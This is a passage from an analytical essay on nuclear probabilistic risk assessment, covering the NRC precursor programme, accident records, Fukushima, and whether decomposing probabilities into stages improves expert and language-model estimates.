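Engineers use computer codes to calculate the physical links, such as whether a given flow of water keeps the fuel covered, and they have tested the codes on experimental rigs. The most ambitious was LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho built to simulate a broken pipe. Severe accidents are harder to reproduce, so the main evidence about them comes from the accidents themselves. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, American analysts calculated that one to two hours may have passed between the first damage to the fuel and the first movement of melted fuel, and two to three more before large amounts moved in two of the three reactors. Siu and colleagues judge these results broadly consistent with the plant owner's data and with separate calculations. But the analysts already knew which pumps had stopped and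 when, so the agreement supports the physics in the model but not any estimate of how likely the pumps were to stop.

### Near misses

Lewis and colleagues also recommended that the NRC analyse events that could have led to a serious accident. According to Coyne, they did so partly because they doubted whether WASH-1400 had included all the important accident sequences. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Its analysts take something that happened at a plant, mark the affected equipment as failed in the plant's model, and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. The event generally counts as a precursor if that chance, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million.

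Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives the latest of these counts. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 at a first screening, examined the other 24 and classed nine of them as precursors. An inspection finding added a tenth. In July, for example, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply, shut down automatically and started its diesel generators. The analysts put the chance of core damage at four in a million.

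The count depends on the threshold, which varies from plant to plant for events that interrupt operation. When a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024, the calculated chance of core damage was six in a million. That was higher than at South Texas, but the event did not count because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million.

The programme recorded 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. With roughly 95 reactors running, that is about one per 13 reactor-years. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total calculated risk. The analysts found no new ways for components to fail, which is modest evidence that the models' lists of such failures are fairly complete for the kinds of event that happen every few years.

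Precursors test the early part of an accident sequence. Analysts can count power failures that coincide with a broken generator, and if there are more than the model implies, the model is wrong. The remaining steps to core damage didn't happen, so their probability has to come from the model. The NRC therefore can't confirm its core damage frequencies by adding up the risk from precursors.

### Core damage, predicted and observed

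Analysts have compared nuclear risk models with actual accidents, mostly since Fukushima. Siu and colleagues collected several of these comparisons and added one for the United States. Raju (2014) made another in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. The accident counts differ mainly because the analysts define an accident differently.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
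|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Significant melting of fuel at commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Core damage at power reactors, without questionable cases | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 |
| Accidents at the top of the international severity scale | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| Core damage at American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 |

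Raju counts eight accidents. All the worldwide counts treat the three Fukushima reactors as separate accidents. Raju defends this because each reactor also adds its own years to the total operating experience. But one tsunami caused all three accidents, and the usual statistical methods require independent events.

American plant models give much lower figures. In the recent studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed, covering 61 reactors, the estimates ranged from one core-damage accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, with an average of about one in 20,000. At that average rate, the expected number of accidents in the world's 15,400 reactor-years would be 0.77. By the narrower count of core damage, there were six, and the chance of six or more at that rate is about one in 7,000. Treating Fukushima as a single accident reduces the count to four, and the chance of four or more is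 about one in 125.

The world's reactors as a group have almost certainly had a higher accident rate than the models give for American reactors now. This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because nobody built them to describe Chernobyl, or any reactor as it was in 1966, when one of the six accidents happened. A fairer test uses only American light-water reactors, which had one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. At a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number was 0.19, and the chance of at least one was 17%.

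A single accident is weak evidence about the true American rate. If that rate were the worldwide one of about four in 10,000 reactor-years, eight times the models' average, the chance of exactly one accident would have been 33%, compared with 16% at the models' rate. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the higher rate. But for a fleet of 100 reactors, the chance of a core-damage accident in the next ten years is about 5% at the models' average rate and about 33% at the worldwide rate. Siu and colleagues calculate that the American record is compatible with any rate from one accident in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 1,250.

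The record says more about the boldest claims. Raju took the figures that manufacturers and officials had given for reactors planned or built in India:

- 7.08 in 10 million reactor-years for a French design, the EPR;
- 5.09 in 10 million for an American design, the AP1000;
- one in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

He first assumed that all accident rates were equally plausible, then updated that assumption using the worldwide record. Even on assumptions that favour the industry, the probability that the true rate was as low as one in 10 million was below one in 10²³. He got much the same answer when he let safety improve exponentially over time or vary between regions.

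Raju's calculation refutes any claim of such a rate for the reactors that have been running. Whether it also counts against the new designs depends on how much they have in common with the old ones, which can't be determined from the accident record. The manufacturers won't be able to show that they were right either, because demonstrating a rate of 5.09 in 10 million with 95% confidence would take 400 reactors of the same design about 15,000 years, even with no accidents.

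### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan's coast sent a tsunami over the sea defences of Fukushima Daiichi, disabling 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates how unlikely a careless analyst might have judged such a failure to be. If each generator has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, then exactly 12 of the 13 will fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

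At Fukushima, the error was partly about an initiating event. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the water reached about 14 metres. Historical records of large tsunamis are short and patchy, so estimates of how often such waves occur are mostly judgment. A bad estimate can make a model's result wrong even if the model's structure is sound.

It was also a failure of completeness. A model that left out flooding of the generators by the sea would give the wrong answer, however good its data on equipment failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model puts core damage from equipment failures alone at once in 100,000 years, and that a wave high enough to flood the generators comes once in 1,000 years and always leads to core damage. The true frequency of core damage is then about 100 times the calculated one.

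Analysts have often added an accident route to their models only after a real event revealed it. WASH-1400 gave only cursory treatment to the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and detailed fire models came later. Analysts did find one omission before it led to an accident. Around 1990 a French study found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent during shutdown as at full power, and the NRC then commissioned shutdown studies of two American plants. Lewis and colleagues had warned that event and fault trees can't be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts can at most show with reasonable assurance that the missing routes add little to the risk.

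According to Siu and colleagues, the ranges that analysts give for core damage frequencies typically reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not about the model itself or scenarios outside its scope, such as sabotage. Many of the studies that plant owners submit give no range.

### Software

Modern plants increasingly use digital systems to detect trouble and start safety equipment, but there is no generally accepted way to estimate how often the software will fail. Coyne lists these systems among the changes behind the NRC's current research on risk.

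Software fails when it receives an input from the plant that its programmers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out as pumps do. Every identical copy that receives the same input will also fail, so two channels running the same program don't provide the redundancy that two pumps do. To calculate the failure rate, an analyst would need to know how often that input occurs, which requires knowing where the mistake is. But once the mistake was known, the programmers would fix it, and the existing operating record would then describe an earlier version of the program.

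The NRC has addressed this mainly through design rules. Since 1993 its policy has required applicants to consider whether a software fault could disable redundant channels together and, if so, to provide a different means of performing the same function. In 2023 the Commission agreed that applicants could instead use risk assessment to justify other measures. Applicants who do so still need an estimate of how likely the software is to fail, or at least an upper bound. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had recommended using bounds in such cases, stating the limits of knowledge openly, and not pressing analysts to quantify what nobody can.

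### The case for using the models anyway

Defenders of PRA value it mainly for finding weak points and comparing options. While working on WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team found that a check-valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk of core melt in the pressurized-water reactor they studied. Engineers had dealt with it at the reactors concerned by the time of the Lewis review. Later studies drew attention to the loss of all electrical power and to fires and floods inside the plant. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise defends the method as a way to find a system's weaknesses before it fails. She adds that experts are best used on the parts of an analysis where they have real experience.

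If an analyst runs the same model with and without a proposed change, many of the model's errors appear in both results and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Siu and colleagues say this makes the difference less sensitive to many of the uncertainties than either total. The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor-year as small.

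Critics reply that comparisons can also go wrong. Errors cancel only when the same people make them in the same way on both sides of the comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to two plants of the same design whose calculated risks differed by a factor of 13. When analysts recalculated, the difference fell to a factor of two. Most of the original gap had come from the analysis, so it would have misled anyone who used it to decide which plant needed attention.

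They also fail to cancel when the model omits the main route to an accident. For example, the careless analysis of Fukushima's generators implies that a fourteenth generator would cut the chance of losing all of them by a factor of ten, and that a sea wall would achieve nothing. In the actual tsunami, a sea wall could have saved the plant, while another generator in the same place would probably have flooded with the rest.

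Regulators also still use overall accident probabilities. The NRC's goal is less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, as Raju notes, and India's licensing guidelines suggest one in 100,000 for new plants. Raju argues that the industry's conduct in liability disputes shows that it doesn't trust the figures when its money is at stake. That inference is weaker than his statistics, since a company may refuse a very small chance of a ruinous loss even if it believes the estimate.

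The defence of nuclear risk models is strongest when one model is used to compare similar designs whose parts have good records. It gives little support to a total probability of one in several million. That figure is so small because modellers multiply many numbers together and believe they have left out nothing important.

### Four tests of comparability

Other fields can use the nuclear method, but they benefit from the checks on nuclear models only where they resemble nuclear power in the ways that made those checks possible. Four questions cover most of the relevant similarities.

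- Is the system bounded? A reactor has a fence, a fixed design and a list of equipment, so analysts can at least go through everything inside. Even then the largest surprise came from outside the fence, and a system whose surroundings react to it would be harder to enclose.
- Do the parts have failure records of their own? Pumps and valves do, while pressure vessels and software don't. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers don't assemble today's advanced AI models from components that people designed and can interpret one by one, which leaves it unclear what the parts would be.
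- Does physical knowledge show how the parts combine? Engineers can calculate whether one pump is enough to cool a core, and they can test the answer on a rig. Without knowledge of this kind, the links in the diagram are opinions too, and experts have to supply them along with the numbers.
- Can people count precursors against a known exposure? The NRC requires plants to report certain kinds of event and knows how many reactors were running, so 74 precursors in ten years is a rate that it can compare with earlier decades. If incidents come to light only when somebody chooses to publish them, and nobody knows how many systems were in use or for how long, a rising count may mean more danger, more use or more candour.

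## The mathematics of building a probability from parts

Splitting an accident into stages is clearly worthwhile when operating records exist for the stages but not for the accident. When experts have to supply the numbers, the benefit is less clear and depends on whether their errors about the parts combine into a smaller error than they would have made about the whole.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

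Take an accident with one initiating event and two safeguards. Its frequency is exactly

F = f × P(first safeguard fails | initiating event) × P(second fails | initiating event and first failure),

where f is the frequency of the initiating event and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula doesn't assume that the safeguards fail independently, because each probability takes the earlier failures as given. If the answer is wrong, the fault lies in the numbers or in a route that the formula leaves out.

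Suppose the initiating event happens once in 1,000 years and each of two safeguards fails one time in 100. The estimated frequency is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million per year. Suppose also that the three inputs are median estimates with lognormal uncertainty and error factors of 3 for the initiating event, 3 for the first safeguard and 10 for the second.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the variance of ln F is

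Var(ln F) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2(ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃).

Each σ is the standard deviation of one input's logarithm. Each ρ is the correlation between the errors in two inputs, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For a lognormal quantity, the logarithm of the error factor, ln(EF), is 1.645σ, so the same formula works with ln(EF) in place of σ.

If the errors are independent, every ρ is zero and the formula reduces to the rule applied to the pipe-break ratios. Here ln(EF) = √(1.10² + 1.10² + 2.30²) ≈ 2.78, which gives a combined error factor of about 16. If the errors are perfectly correlated, every ρ is 1 and the right-hand side becomes (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃)², so the logarithms add and the error factors multiply to 3 × 3 × 10 = 90.

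The table compares these results with a direct estimate that has the same median and an error factor of 100. All frequencies are per ten million years, so the median is 1 in every row.

| Estimate | Error factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From parts, independent errors | 16 | 0.06 | 16 | 4.2 |
| From parts, every correlation 0.5 | 42 | 0.02 | 42 | 13 |
| From parts, errors move together | 90 | 0.01 | 90 | 42 |
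| Direct | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 50 |

The estimate from parts is much more precise when the errors are independent, but only slightly more precise when they move together. The mean also rises tenfold from the first row to the third, although the estimates and error factors stay the same. An analyst who reports the mean therefore has to make an assumption about how the errors are related, and may do so without noticing by running software that samples each input independently.

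Errors in two estimates can be correlated even when the failures are independent. Two safeguards might share no equipment, so that one failing makes the other no more likely to fail. But if one engineer estimated both failure probabilities and was too optimistic about maintenance, both estimates will be too low. Errors can also be negatively correlated. An expert who has a good idea of the overall probability but not of how it divides between two stages will tend to overestimate one when she underestimates the other. The product is then more precise than the first row suggests.

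### How precise the parts have to be

The second safeguard contributes about two-thirds of the variance in the independent case. Reducing its error factor from 10 to 3 would lower the combined error factor from 16 to 6.7, while learning the initiating frequency exactly would lower it only to 13.

The formula also gives a break-even point. Suppose a direct estimate has an error factor of 100 and an analyst splits the question into equally uncertain stages. To beat the direct estimate, each stage needs an error factor below the following:

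| Number of stages | If errors are independent | If errors move together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Splitting a probability into many stages helps only if experts can estimate each stage much more accurately than the final probability. Ten stage estimates, each with an error factor of 5, produce a less accurate result than estimating the final probability directly, even if their errors are independent.

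Direct estimates are much more precise when people have counted the event itself. The four steam generator tube ruptures in 1,133 reactor-years give a rate with an error factor of about 2, if the ruptures happened at random and at a steady rate. An analyst could instead multiply expert estimates of how often cracks start, how often they grow and how often inspectors miss them, but if each estimate had an error factor of 3, the product would have an error factor of 6.7.

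The analysis so far assumes that the experts' stated ranges are accurate. If the true error factors in the worked example were 9, 9 and 100, the combined figure would be about 260 instead of 16. Splitting the task may not cure such overconfidence. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of programming students' estimates, whether or not the students had divided the work into subtasks. If people are equally overconfident about the direct question, its error factor of 100 is also too small, and the comparison between the two methods may change little. The comparison is misleading if only the ranges for the parts are overconfident.

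The lognormal distribution is also unsuitable for stages that are likely to happen, because it can give probabilities above 1. For example, a probability with a median of 0.5 and an error factor of 10 would have a 95th percentile of 5. For such stages, analysts need a distribution limited to values between 0 and 1, and the simple rule for combining error factors no longer holds.

### Random error in a weighted average

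The best-known theoretical result in favour of decomposition concerns a different calculation. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, considered an expert who estimates the probability of an event A by first dividing the possibilities into background events B₁ to Bₙ, exactly one of which must occur. The expert judges how likely each background event is, and how likely A would be in each case. The analyst then calculates

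P(A) = P(A|B₁)P(B₁) + … + P(A|Bₙ)P(Bₙ).

This is a weighted average, whereas the accident sequence above was a product.

Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, an engineering dissertation, sets out their model of error. Each answer is the sum of a "true score" and a random error. The true score is the answer the expert would give on average if asked many times with no memory of earlier answers. Errors in the conditional probabilities may be correlated with one another, and so may errors in the weights, but errors of one kind are unrelated to errors of the other. Write aᵢ for the true score of P(A|Bᵢ) and wᵢ for that of P(Bᵢ), and let Cᵢⱼ and Dᵢⱼ be the covariances of the errors in the conditional probabilities and in the weights. The variance of the calculated P(A) is then the sum, over every pair i and j, of

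wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ + aᵢaⱼDᵢⱼ + CᵢⱼDᵢⱼ.

The first term is usually where the gain comes from, because the weights are fractions and multiplying them together shrinks the error.

For example, suppose an engineer estimates how likely a crew is to restore cooling within an hour, and her answers on different days would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The question can be divided into four equally likely situations, with true scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If her answer for each situation also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors are independent, and records give the weights exactly, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1/√4 = 0.05. This halves her random error, even though she knows no more about each situation than she knew about the whole.

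If she must also judge the weights, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, the result is about 0.075, and half the gain is lost. This assumes that she makes the weights add up to one, so that overstating one understates the others.

Ravinder and colleagues concluded that decomposition can reduce random error considerably, particularly when experts can judge the components more precisely than the target event. They also concluded that adding components helps only up to a point. Correlated errors are one reason for this limit. If the errors in the engineer's conditional probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 and the weights are exact, using four situations reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.079, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.071.

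Their result covers only random error. An engineer who gives the same wrong answer every day has no random error in this model, because her true score is itself wrong. More consistent answers needn't be closer to the truth, although the graduate business students in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* became both more consistent and more accurate.

The result also does not apply to a chain of safeguards. A mistake in one part of a weighted average affects only that part's share of the total, but if one factor in a product is ten times too high, so is the answer. Splitting one factor into two with unrelated errors reduces the variance of the logarithm only if the new factors are easier to estimate than the old one. A full PRA involves both calculations. Adding up the accident sequences gives some protection against random error, as long as no single sequence dominates the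 total and the same doubtful number doesn't appear in all of them.

Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, modeled how the choice of background events affects both the expert's conditional estimates and their precision. When the probabilities of the background events are fairly precise, the results resemble those for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides the population into groups that differ from one another but whose members are alike. For core damage, this would favour asking separately about years with and without a large earthquake, rather than about odd and even years. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, warn that a poor choice of how far to split an estimate can lead to significant inaccuracies.

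Some claims for decomposition are much stronger than this. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues compare a direct estimate of the probability that an opponent will attack with one built from the opponent's costs, benefits and chances of success. They report a variance of 0.0556 for the direct estimate and 0.0000224 for the decomposed one. But they assumed almost complete ignorance for the direct estimate, and the second figure is essentially noise from their simulation. With their inputs, the decomposed probability of attacking an undefended target is two-thirds. Estimating two-thirds from 10,000 random draws, as they did, gives a variance of (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000 = 0.0000222. A longer simulation would have reduced it further without adding any information about the opponent. Ríos Insua and colleagues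 accept that the direct method can do better when the direct information is very precise, but their comparison can't show how precise it has to be.

### Errors in the same direction

Suppose a catastrophe requires six stages to happen, and an expert understates the probability of each by a fifth. Her final probability is then 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 of the true one, which is too low by a factor of nearly four. If each stage's true probability is one-half, the true final probability is about 1.6% and her estimate is about 0.4%. If she instead overstated each stage's probability by a fifth, her final probability would be about three times the true one.

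When the probabilities of several stages are multiplied together, errors in random directions partly cancel. Their typical combined size on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of stages, while the effect of a shared bias grows in proportion to the number of stages. Adding experts doesn't reduce a bias they all share, and their agreement may make the answer look more reliable than it is.

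*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on a forecasting and charity forum, cites several writers who argue that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages reliably understates the probability of the final event. Any such error must come from the conditional probabilities or from omitted routes to the event, because the product is exact when the conditional probabilities are right and there is only one route. People can easily get the conditional probabilities wrong. For example, if faulty maintenance can ruin both of a plant's pumps, an expert who estimates the second pump's chance of failure without considering that the first has failed will get a product that is too low.

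Other biases work in the opposite direction. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among the events the analyst lists, which means one-half each for a safeguard that either works or fails. If an expert's estimates shift a tenth of the way towards one-half, a true failure probability of 0.01 becomes 0.059, and the estimated probability of two such safeguards both failing is about 35 times the true value. But if six stages each have a true probability of 0.9, the same shift lowers each to 0.86 and makes their product about a quarter too low.

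Drift of this kind therefore overstates the risk in a nuclear sequence of rare failures and understates it in a chain of likely steps. "Reliably underestimates" is too strong as a general rule, although it may well describe chains of likely steps.

### The chance that the model is wrong

So far the structure has been correct and only the numbers uncertain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2010, ask what to believe when the structure may be wrong as well. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

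P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A risk assessment supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if the assessment's reasoning A is sound. In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

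A one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific paper is seriously wrong is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and papers can be seriously wrong without being retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" divides failures into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of the model. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation failures include the mix-up between imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

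Long arguments offer more opportunities for error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. Even if the chance of a mistake at each step were only one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Most mistakes wouldn't mean that the collider was dangerous, so the risk could be far below 0.3%. But whether it is below two in a billion also depends on how likely the danger would be if the argument were wrong, which the analysis doesn't address.

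In the worked example, suppose there is one chance in 100 that the model omits a route to core damage with a frequency of 0.0001 per year. The possible route adds

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 per year,

or one in a million. The mean of the model itself, with independent errors, is about four in ten million. The overall figure is therefore about 1.4 in a million, and roughly 70% of it comes from a route that isn't in the model and may not exist.

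Searching for omitted routes is therefore more useful than refining the model's inputs. Establishing that all three inputs exactly equal their median values would lower the overall figure only to 1.1 in a million. Searching for omitted routes thoroughly enough to reduce the chance of having missed this one from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would lower it to about 0.5 in a million.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty might generally lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but not when the estimate is already extremely low, since practically any other value would be higher. Correcting the model's figure of one in ten million can lower it by at most one in ten million, but could raise it by a thousand times that amount if the model has missed something.

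The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* says that an argument trusted at 99% can reduce a probability by at most a factor of 100. This holds if a reader would return to her earlier estimate on finding the argument worthless. If she put core damage at one in 10,000 per year before seeing the model, and she trusts the model at 99%, she can't reasonably go below one in a million per year, however small the model's estimate is.

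A second argument can lower this floor. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A later analysis of whether a larger collider could create dangerous black holes used three arguments in this way. The first was that such black holes would evaporate, and the last was that even stable ones were harmless, because otherwise cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago. Two plant models by separate teams would give much less reassurance if both teams started from the same list of initiating events.

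### Whether a direct estimate includes the missing routes

A direct estimate can allow for routes that a model leaves out. This seems a considerable advantage in the worked example, where most of the risk comes from such a route. The usual reply is that an expert can include only what she thinks of. If no engineer has considered a flood that disables every generator, asking about core damage instead of generators won't bring it to mind. The bias towards listed events makes this worse, because when a question lists no events, each expert relies on the accidents she happens to remember.

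The reply is mostly right, but it leaves out one way to allow for unknown routes to an accident: an expert can start from how often accidents have happened instead of imagining how they might. The worldwide record of about one core-damage accident in 2,600 reactor-years counts accidents whether or not anyone had foreseen how they would happen. An estimate based on it will be too high for a modern plant if designers have since closed some of those routes, but the expert doesn't have to think of every route herself. She can't use this method without a record of the catastrophe or of something close to it.

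A modeler can make a similar allowance by adding a line for everything else, as the pipe-break panel did with "unanticipated" aging. Someone has to estimate that line directly, and in the worked example both of its numbers were invented. Experience provides only a loose upper limit. American light-water reactors had one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. A route with a frequency of one in 1,000 reactor-years would probably have caused about four accidents in that time. A route with a frequency of one in 10,000 would have caused about 0.4, so this record doesn't rule it out.

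The modeler therefore still has to make a direct judgment, but only about the remainder. A critic can see how much of the total that judgment accounts for, which isn't possible with a single direct figure.

### Conditions for a useful decomposition

Cho reports J. Scott Armstrong's 1985 argument that splitting an estimate into segments improves accuracy when the segments are relatively independent, tend to be equally important, and are backed by valid and reliable information. Armstrong was analysing sums. For a chain of conditional probabilities, good information matters most, because multiplication does not average out errors in poor inputs. Someone must know each stage well enough to meet the break-even precision and be able to judge it assuming the earlier stages have happened.

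Independence here has to mean that the errors in the stage estimates are independent. An analyst can get closer to this by giving the stages to different experts with different data, and can test for a shared bias with seed questions about similar stages. Equal importance matters less in a product, but considering it can help an analyst avoid dividing a well-understood stage while leaving undivided the stage that contributes most of the uncertainty.

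The decomposition also has to be nearly complete, especially when the calculated frequency is low. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that the model omits a route to catastrophe with a frequency of one in 10,000 per year. That possibility adds one in a million per year to the expected frequency, which hardly affects a calculated figure of one in 1,000 but is ten times a calculated figure of one in ten million. A modeler defending a figure that low therefore needs strong evidence that nothing important is missing.

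## Which kind of estimate has proved more accurate where the answer is known

Psychologists can test whether people judge the parts of a problem well enough for decomposition to improve their estimates, as long as the answers can be looked up. Many experiments have therefore used almanac facts, and the results depend heavily on the kind of fact.

### Large numbers and ordinary ones

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate ten quantities either directly or by estimating the components of a formula for each one. They scored answers by an error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the correct answer, or the reverse if the estimate was too low, so a ratio of 2 means the estimate was either double or half the correct answer. The table gives the geometric mean of the error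 ratios for each group.

| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
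| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Decomposition was more accurate for five of the six large numbers and less accurate for three of the four ordinary ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twentyfold gain on the large numbers, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Only the gains for area, car accidents and wheat were clearly larger than chance would produce.

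For Argentine immigrants, multiplying the components made the estimates worse, because people's estimates of each component varied as widely as their direct estimates of the total. One component was the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two and which an analyst could have supplied. Decomposition worked for wheat, where people disagreed less about the components than about the total.

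MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier experiments and found much the same pattern. In one, decomposition reduced the typical error ratio from 99 to 3.0 for six large quantities on which people disagreed widely, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller quantities on which they agreed. They also cite a 1993 study by Hora, Dodd and Hora, which found decomposition more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. People have little feel for numbers of that size. Armstrong's 1975 paper said that 66.5 billion cards were sent to a radio station's contest, when the correct figure was 66.5 million, and other researchers repeated the error without questioning it.

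Decomposition did little to reduce overconfidence. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, but only 11% were. People who broke the question into parts expected 33% to be that close, and 9% were.

These results may not mean that a plant model estimates core-damage frequency more accurately than a direct question does. A core-damage frequency is also extreme and uncertain, but every extreme number in the experiment was large, and none was a probability. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overstate very small numbers, such as the chance of dying of botulism, but they didn't test any. Participants could also break an unfamiliar total into components closer to everyday life. An engineer who splits core damage into the failures of three safeguards may only be replacing one very small probability with several small ones, each of which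 she must judge assuming the others have already happened.

### Probabilities

Graduate business students in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* estimated probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions. In two experiments, they either judged each probability directly or answered conditional questions about a related event. The researchers then combined those answers in the kind of weighted average that Ravinder and colleagues analysed. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct judgements on a quadratic score, which penalises the squared distance between a probability and the truth.

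The researchers attribute the gain partly to averaging out random error and partly to fewer overly extreme probabilities. The second benefit might not carry over to catastrophes. People are often wrong when they feel sure, so someone who lowers her confidence in a general knowledge answer from 98% to 85% will often improve her score. But if the event is very rare, a similar shift towards 50% makes her estimate worse.

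Results for forecasts of real events are less encouraging. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 people for the probabilities of single events, conditional probabilities, and the probabilities of combinations of events. They calculated the probabilities of the combinations from the first two sets of answers and compared the results with the direct estimates. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of, for example, 70% came no closer to happening 70% of the time. Nor were they better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. Participants forecast combinations about as well as single events, which undercuts the premise that the parts are easier to estimate.

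Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) later reviewed the research in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* and found little evidence that decomposition makes probabilities more accurate, although it does make them more consistent with one another. They suggest that experimenters may have split the problems differently from how the forecasters thought about them, and recommend letting people choose their own decomposition. The pipe-break panel did something like this when it drew up its own list of systems and aging mechanisms.

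niplav (2024), a pseudonymous writer on forecasting, also reviewed the evidence and judged it weak for yes-or-no questions. Much of the favourable research that he found concerned time series, such as estimating a trend and a seasonal pattern separately, which has little in common with multiplying the probabilities of successive events. He then ran a test of his own on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, using 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the model's training. He expected the direct forecasts to win, but the decomposed ones did much better, with an average logarithmic score of −0.206 against −0.439. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 81% when it worked from parts and 64% when it answered directly.

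However, the prompt for direct forecasts allowed only a number, while the prompt for decomposed ones required a list of conditions first. The model may have done better with decomposition because it reasoned at greater length. niplav thinks this is likely, and that multiplication itself still pushes forecasts too close to zero. He proposed a comparison with a model that reasons step by step without a set method, which would separate the two effects.

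A larger test on newer models gave a smaller effect. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro forecast 500 events in late 2025, such as drug approvals and court rulings, with and without three to five sub-questions about each. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, about 6%. About 29% of the events in the full set of questions happened, so a forecaster who always answered 29% would score about 0.21.

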